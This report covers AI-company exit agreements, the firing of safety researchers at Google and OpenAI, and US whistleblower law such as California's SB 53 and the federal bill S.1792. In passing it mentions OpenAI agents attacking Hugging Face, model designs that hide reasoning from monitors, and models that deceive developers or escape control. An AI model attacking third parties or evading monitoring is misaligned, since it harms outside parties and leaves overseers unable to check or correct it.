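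Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published details from leaked company papers. The incorporation documents of the entity that held employees' equity, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, gave OpenAI wide power to cancel units and decide who could take part in sales. OpenAI had also told departing staff in writing that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units, and had given some only seven days to do it.

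Altman's signature shows that the provision was more than a stray line in a human resources form. It doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. His statement that OpenAI had never cancelled any equity may well be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company had no reason to cancel the units of people who had signed and kept quiet.

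Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them, and it removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June CNBC reported that former staff would get the same access to share sales as current staff, which addressed the company's other threat, to limit their access to those sales.

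OpenAI did not release anyone from their confidentiality obligations, so a former researcher who was now free to call the company reckless still could not publish the test result behind that opinion.

That summer, employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, and members of Congress asked for more detail. Senator Schatz's office published a letter pointing out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asking whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. Warren and Trahan asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections because of a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

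### What other companies ask for

Most AI companies don't publish their exit agreements, and much of what the public knows about them dates from 2024 and 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing these terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. It is unclear whether that promise covered former employees with other complaints, such as ones about pay.

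Meta has enforced such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who signed a severance agreement in 2017 and published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book during the case. The order concerned her contract and did not settle whether the book was true.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had noncompete terms, which barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year while Google kept paying them. They could still criticise the company, but a researcher who left in protest might have to spend a year away from her field.

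These examples are too few to show what is normal. They also leave out the ordinary pressure of unvested equity. Any employee who leaves early loses it, and a company does not have to write that loss into an exit agreement. Jacob Coxon lost his unvested equity when he left Anthropic.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

An employer can end a dispute with an employee early by dismissing them. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020. She says she was fired, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

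Gebru had written a paper with Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others about the risks of very large language models. They argued that the models used a great deal of energy, learned prejudice from web text, and could mislead people by producing fluent text without understanding it. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked them to tell her who had objected and why, among other conditions, and said that if they refused, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women in AI research, criticising how Google had treated her and telling colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless.

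Google told Gebru it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work and had reached the reviewers only a day before its deadline. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Thousands of people signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised, but did not say that Google had been wrong to end her employment.

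"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in 2021, so readers can judge whether it left out important research. It is harder to tell whether Google would have treated a flattering paper with the same gaps in the same way.

Axios reported in January 2021 that Google had locked Mitchell's account after she used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of how the company had mistreated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's dismissal.

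Both descriptions could be accurate. An employee who expects a dispute has reason to save evidence before she loses access to it, and it is also reasonable for an employer to forbid staff from copying colleagues' data. Judging this case would depend on which files she took and whether she could have made her case without them, but Google has not published a list of them.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

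OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The company acted after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Izmailov had worked on the Superalignment team before moving to research on reasoning. Little else about his case is public, so the allegation against him is hard to check.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that he had shared his memo about OpenAI's weak security with some board members after a serious security incident, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

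The alleged leak was a separate matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises his defence that he had shared only a benign brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He told Patel that the document was about preparing for AGI, that he had checked it for sensitive material, and that asking outsiders for such feedback was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

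OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. This directly contradicts his account, and only people who attended the meetings or have seen the records know which is right. His account is unusually specific, which makes it easier to disprove, and OpenAI has not publicly contested the details of the conversation. But he was describing his own dismissal and chose what to include. If the brainstorming document were public, readers could see whether a competitor would have learned anything from it, but he may not be free to publish it.

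### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked with people outside the company, at least partly with OpenAI's approval.

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They argued that developers should preserve this written reasoning because it gives people a rare look at how an AI agent decides what to do. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

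According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

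Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the third-party evaluator that the company had asked to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Greenblatt was now investigating OpenAI with its permission while campaigning against a type of model design that it might want to use. Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's chat system and Signal.

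Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The researchers credit her with coining "pacing", the word more than a thousand AI company employees used in their July letter.

About a week after the phone checks in its Astra leak inquiry, OpenAI called the three employees to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

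The researchers say they received the reasons for their dismissal only verbally. The table combines the Journal's article with *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but using Signal was not the only reason |
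| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | All three broke policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had needed the access for work and had asked for its removal nearly a year before; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

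OpenAI's reply about Wang is the strangest of these. If the access wasn't the problem, the problem was presumably what she did with it or something unrelated she did. OpenAI hasn't said which, and she says she shared the message with nobody.

### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they didn't believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had made these contacts "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The directors and executives concerned could confirm or deny this, but none of them has done so in public.

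The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers continue speaking openly with others in the field. They also wanted clear written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

OpenAI responded the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement from the company's research leaders. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI was forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. They agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, had to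 commit to keeping models monitorable, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish a list of accusations, which could harm the researchers and expose the company to a lawsuit, but a poor reason not to share the accusations with the researchers themselves. Balesni invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing and predicted that it wouldn't, because he believed the stated reason was a pretext. OpenAI has not said that it has given them a fuller explanation.

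However, the public has mostly heard from the researchers, who had a strong incentive to leave out anything embarrassing. Because they used disappearing messages, they may be unable to prove that what they sent Greenblatt was harmless.

The researchers haven't settled on a single explanation either. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Scripps News quotes Balesni's view that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Balesni later sounded less certain; according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after an exhausting summer. That is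 quite plausible, since frightened security staff could have treated ordinary contact with Greenblatt as proof of a leak without anyone planning to punish dissent.

### How others reacted

Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. He attributes this partly to OpenAI's record, including Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but accepts that the company may have good reasons it can't share. He gives little weight to OpenAI's agreement with the letter, because the company would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant to act on them.

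*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, emphasises the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September Altman had called it a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. The sequence looks bad, although OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones before Brockman signed. Koch, Turner and Scorah also work with whistleblowers, and they treat the company's silence as more damning than it necessarily is.

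Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Those two employees may have nothing to do with the dismissals, but their account gives Congress a reason to ask how OpenAI treats people who complain.

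The coverage mentions no lawsuit by any of the three. A court case could force both sides to produce their evidence, though private arbitration might keep that evidence from the public.

### When the misconduct is the warning

Employers and dismissed employees often agree on what happened. Google and Mitchell agreed that she had searched through her messages, and OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agreed that he had sent a document to people outside the company. They disagreed about whether the material was confidential, whether someone had given permission, and why the employer cared.

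Raising a concern doesn't exempt an employee from the rules, and someone who has complained for months can also leak a trade secret. A good test is whether the company punishes the same act when a person with no complaints commits it. Korbak's use of disappearing messages looks like an excuse for dismissing him if dozens of his colleagues discussed work that way and kept their jobs, but if OpenAI has dismissed people in sales for the same thing, it looks like the company was enforcing a rule. Only OpenAI can check this, using its own personnel files.

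Confidentiality terms make it harder for an employee to answer a charge of leaking. The best defence is often to publish the document and show that it contains no secrets, but publishing it could be another breach. The employer can call the same document sensitive without showing it to anyone. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, but it is close to the truth about dismissals.

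Clear rules would remove some of the uncertainty. In October Anthropic announced that METR staff would get employee-like access to its systems, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking that kind of information, so Anthropic's rule would not have excused them if the suspicion was right. But under such a rule they would have known in advance what they could not share, and would have had a good defense if they had complied.

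On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but it didn't. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have far less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. All three dismissed researchers objected that these conditions would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni said that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

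Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are defensible because an employee can be wrong, and an evaluator shouldn't report gossip as a finding. But suppose Dana's company adopted the same terms, and she told an evaluator that her manager had cut "not ready" from her assessment. If the evaluator couldn't get the draft, he would have to ask the company for confirmation to publish her story, which would reveal that someone had talked.

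## Protection under United States law

A private company in the United States can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason, and no federal whistleblower law covers the whole private sector. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as nuclear energy and airlines, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. In 2023 there was no such law for AI, so an employee who wanted to warn an authority about a dangerous model had to rely on laws written for other problems, mostly fraud.

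### What an employee had in 2023

| Law | Who could use it | Subject of the report | Recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of publicly traded companies | Fraud, including fraud on shareholders, and breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor or internal investigator | Job back, lost pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of any company who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Breaches of securities law | The Commission | Job back, double the lost pay; sometimes a share of the penalty |
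| Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Anyone with information for the Commission | Possible breaches of securities law | The Commission's staff | The Commission can penalise the company |
| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Employees below supervisor level, acting together | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the labour board, sometimes the public | Job back, lost pay |
| Trade-secret immunity (2016) | Any individual | Suspected lawbreaking | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no job protection |
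| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Breaches of any federal, state or local law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate | Job back, damages, civil penalties |

In 2023, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections covered employees of Google and Microsoft but generally not those of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares didn't trade publicly. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public as planned, their employees will be covered too.

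An employee who is punished after telling a manager about a fraud may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation doesn't cover people who complain only inside the company, so that law would help the employee only if they had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission before the company punished them.

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than giving that person a right to sue. A company can break the rule simply by writing a confidentiality agreement that appears to rule out such contact. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the Commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

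LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for frontier AI employees, because most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California. The section covers reports about violations of any kind of law, but not reports about conduct that no law prohibits.

The two Google reviewers who wanted to hold back Bard in March 2023 could have sent their assessment to a government agency. If Google had fired them for it, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would have helped only if they believed Google was committing fraud or breaking securities law. Section 1102.5 would have required some other law that Google was breaking, and none plainly forbade releasing a chatbot that gave bad diving advice. The National Labor Relations Act protects complaints about working conditions, which generally don't include customer safety. Google could also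 have sued the reviewers over any trade secrets in the document, because the immunity covers only disclosures made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The gap was a little narrower than this example suggests. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that her employer is breaking the law, so if Google had advertised Bard's advice as safe, a lawyer might have built a case on false advertising. Courts in many states also let employees sue if their dismissal violates a clear public policy. But LawAI points out that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply this doctrine, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk one's job.

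### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements led employees to invoke Rule 21F-17. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a letter in which whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. They argued that the agreements made no exception for reports to the Commission, required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and made them waive any whistleblower award. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

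The complaint has led to no publicly known penalty. The Commission normally investigates confidentially, so its silence doesn't show whether it rejected the complaint, dropped it or is still looking into it.

Even a clear win would only have freed employees to tell the Commission about breaches of securities law. A researcher who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would still have needed a reason to think the company was misleading investors.

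### California's SB 53

The California Legislature filled part of the gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the working group whose advice shaped SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

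SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

The new protection covers only those employees of a developer who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A safety tester would normally qualify, but a recruiter wouldn't, and an engineer who trains models might not.

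A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if she has reasonable cause to believe that it comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of three ways listed in the law: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

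Dana's chatbot clearly doesn't qualify. Its wrong doses might eventually injure more than fifty people, but they would injure them one at a time and by none of the listed means.

She is also protected if she reports that the company has broken the transparency rules in SB 53, and this protection may prove more useful in practice. When Bommasani and colleagues advised the governor, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any existing law, but large frontier developers must now publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

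Because these are breaches of state law, employees outside the safety team can report them under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to do so. The rules still leave much uncovered. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company lied about a model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. That is far below $1 billion, so the lie wouldn't concern a catastrophic risk unless the attacks could also kill or injure enough people.

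Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not punish them for making these reports or use a contract to prevent them. The list does not include the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who reported lawbreaking to that office could rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies generally, but one who reported a danger but no lawbreaking might have no protection.

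Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose fear is sincere but poorly founded may therefore have no protection from being fired if the company identifies her.

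An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

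The rule about proof matters because employers nearly always give another reason for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would make OpenAI prove its explanation in court only if she had reported a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules, and her concerns, as described, seem more like Dana's.

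The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might have a better argument. Mikita Balesni says he discussed his proposal about models' written reasoning with a board member and a senior executive. If he had reasonable cause to think the alternative designs created a catastrophic danger, SB 53 could protect those conversations. It wouldn't protect his contact with Ryan Greenblatt, because an outside researcher isn't a permitted recipient. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for the outside contact alone.

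SB 53 doesn't include journalists, publishers or members of the public among the permitted recipients of employees' reports, so its text doesn't support some press accounts that say it protects employees who speak publicly. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass a report to legislators or other agencies, and from January 2027 must publish an annual summary without identifying details. That summary should give outsiders their first official figures on how many frontier AI employees use the law.

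### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI, but employees there can also report many dangers under general private-sector whistleblower laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Employees generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for employers likely to destroy evidence.

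According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and New York is the exception. Illinois is another. According to LawAI, the Illinois statute also protects employees who report legal but dangerous activities to government agencies or their superiors, as long as they believe in good faith that the danger exists.

These laws fit Dana's case much better than SB 53 does, because her transcripts are good evidence of a specific danger. An employee in Chicago or New York who gives a warning like hers may have stronger protection than one in San Francisco, even though California is the state with a whistleblower law written for AI.

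### The federal bills

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792. The companion bill in the House is H.R. 3460 (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, 2025). A supporter quoted by Senator Coons's office (2025) argued that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that could endanger the public.

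The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act.

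The bill sets no minimum number of casualties or model size, so Dana would probably qualify, but two details could cause her trouble. First, the bill protects reports about a failure to respond to a danger, and her first memo would describe a danger that her managers hadn't yet had a chance to deal with. Second, its definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. If her company had built the chatbot into its office software, it might argue that the bill didn't apply, though other parts of the definition are broad enough to counter that argument.

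Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. A successful employee would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay, and compensation, including legal costs. The company couldn't use a contract to make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

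In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues say this version added contractors, but Grassley's original bill, S.1792, already includes them. They also describe whistleblower terms in the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, but consider Grassley's original bill the strongest of the three.

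None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass S.1792 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on 5 November. The House passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but a vote to open debate in the Senate had failed the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to add other provisions to it. It is unclear whether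 the whistleblower amendment will survive.

If S.1792 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The change in control won't necessarily hurt the bill, since it has sponsors in both parties, but it will compete for time with many other AI proposals.

### Whether a federal law would override the states

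Some of those proposals would replace state AI laws with national rules. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), on 16 October Politico published one of them, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It doesn't list whistleblower protection among the overridden subjects, so general laws such as section 1102.5 would probably survive, and the ban on retaliation in SB 53 might too.

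But the draft could weaken SB 53 indirectly. SB 53 is useful to employees largely because it requires companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. If a federal law cancelled those requirements, an employee who saw her company ignore its framework might no longer have a breach of California law to report. She would have to show a catastrophic danger or find a breach of the new federal rules.

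After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said within days that it would revise its leaked draft AI safety bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that federal law set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). A bill along those lines should leave SB 53's protections in place.

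The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has moved in the same direction. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while keeping generally applicable laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand.

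### What the drafters disagree about

The main dispute is whether the law should protect employees only when they report a breach of law. Companies can look up what the law requires, and a judge can decide whether someone reasonably thought it was being broken. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a researcher reasonably feared that next year's model would deceive its developers. But the law often lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold cite Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether it and its successors were legal, and the Supreme Court was still correcting lower courts in 2005. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

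Legislators who protect reports of danger still have to decide how serious the danger must be. LawAI describes a hypothetical model that gives excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The model could help kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives aren't on SB 53's list of weapons. A "substantial and specific danger" standard would cover it, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have applied that phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

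SB 53's narrowness helped it politically. LawAI thinks its drafters were trying to avoid controversy, and an earlier version passed the state senate 37 to 0 less than a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

Choosing whether to protect only safety staff or all staff involves a similar trade-off. Safety staff are the most likely to see a dangerous test result, and a law limited to them gives fewer people a legal reason to take sensitive files to the authorities. But companies reassign people, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with whole teams, and someone transferred to a product group might lose her protection. An engineer who overhears that a test was skipped may also know as much as the tester. Covering all staff seems better, because the list of permitted recipients already limits where the information can go.

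An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by LawAI, covered contractors and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law has a lower threshold but covers only employees. Leaving out contractors is odd in a law about testing, since outsiders do a good deal of it. Sayidali and colleagues would go further and protect unpaid academics and volunteer testers, whom even the federal bills omit. A company can cut off a tester's access after an unwelcome finding by invoking its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues concede that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to cut someone off, and a court would often struggle to tell whether a company was enforcing its terms or retaliating. The usual remedies also don't suit volunteers, who have no job or lost pay to recover.

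The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers. Since 2012 it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, according to Bullock and Arnold. Such awards can make up for a damaged career, which reinstatement may not. S.1792 includes no such awards, but an employee might still earn one under the False Claims Act if her company had cheated the federal government, for example by selling it a system with invented safety results.

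Rewards of this kind are paid out of penalties, and AI companies face few large ones. If California paid the 10 to 30 percent that the Commission pays, a maximum $1 million penalty would yield between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms. Rewards could also encourage weak claims. They would most help employees whose companies had broken a law that carries a heavy fine, and those employees already have the best protection.

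The companies' best argument for narrow whistleblower laws is the need to protect trade secrets. Employees could take them to a competitor, and a criminal could learn from a disclosure how to repeat a dangerous result. LawAI suggests designating a government office that can handle such information securely. This would address most of the objection to reports made to the government, but not the objection to public disclosure.

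The federal bill protects a "lawful act" of reporting, but the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking. If an employee gave a regulator secret test results about a danger that broke no law, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that extends the immunity.

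Sayidali and colleagues propose two more additions. The first would penalise companies for imposing broad confidentiality agreements, as Rule 21F-17 does. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that such agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. The second would state that cancelling someone's equity counts as retaliation. S.1792 already bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could cover a former employee's shares, but settling that question in court might take years.

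A final question is whether the law should protect someone who reports only that a company broke its own policy. It is usually easier to prove that a company skipped a promised test than to prove that this created a danger, and the public may have relied on the promise. But a company that can be sued over its promises has a reason to make vaguer ones. SB 53 partly deals with this by specifying the subjects a large developer's framework must cover, though the company still decides how strict to be. The company can also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. S.1792 doesn't protect reports about broken policies as such, so an employee would have to connect the breach to a danger or a violation of federal law.

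### Telling a journalist

No American law or bill described here gives an employee a general right to take a safety concern to a reporter. Two Boeing auditors sued under Sarbanes-Oxley after the company fired them for talking to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court covering California and Washington state ruled that the act doesn't protect leaks to the media. Section 1102.5, SB 53, S.1792 and the New York and Illinois statutes also limit protection to disclosures made to officials or people connected with the employer. Trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence, so it doesn't extend to publication.

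The National Labor Relations Act is a partial exception. It sometimes protects employees who act together to tell the press about their pay or working conditions, so a group of safety researchers could probably complain publicly that their team was too small to do its work. Their claim to protection would be much weaker if they criticised the product itself. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

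Dana would therefore have no safe way to give her transcripts to a newspaper. If S.1792 became law, she could give them to a member of Congress, who could read them at a public hearing. Reporters could then write about the wrong doses in them, and her disclosure to Congress would be protected.

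## Protection under European and British law

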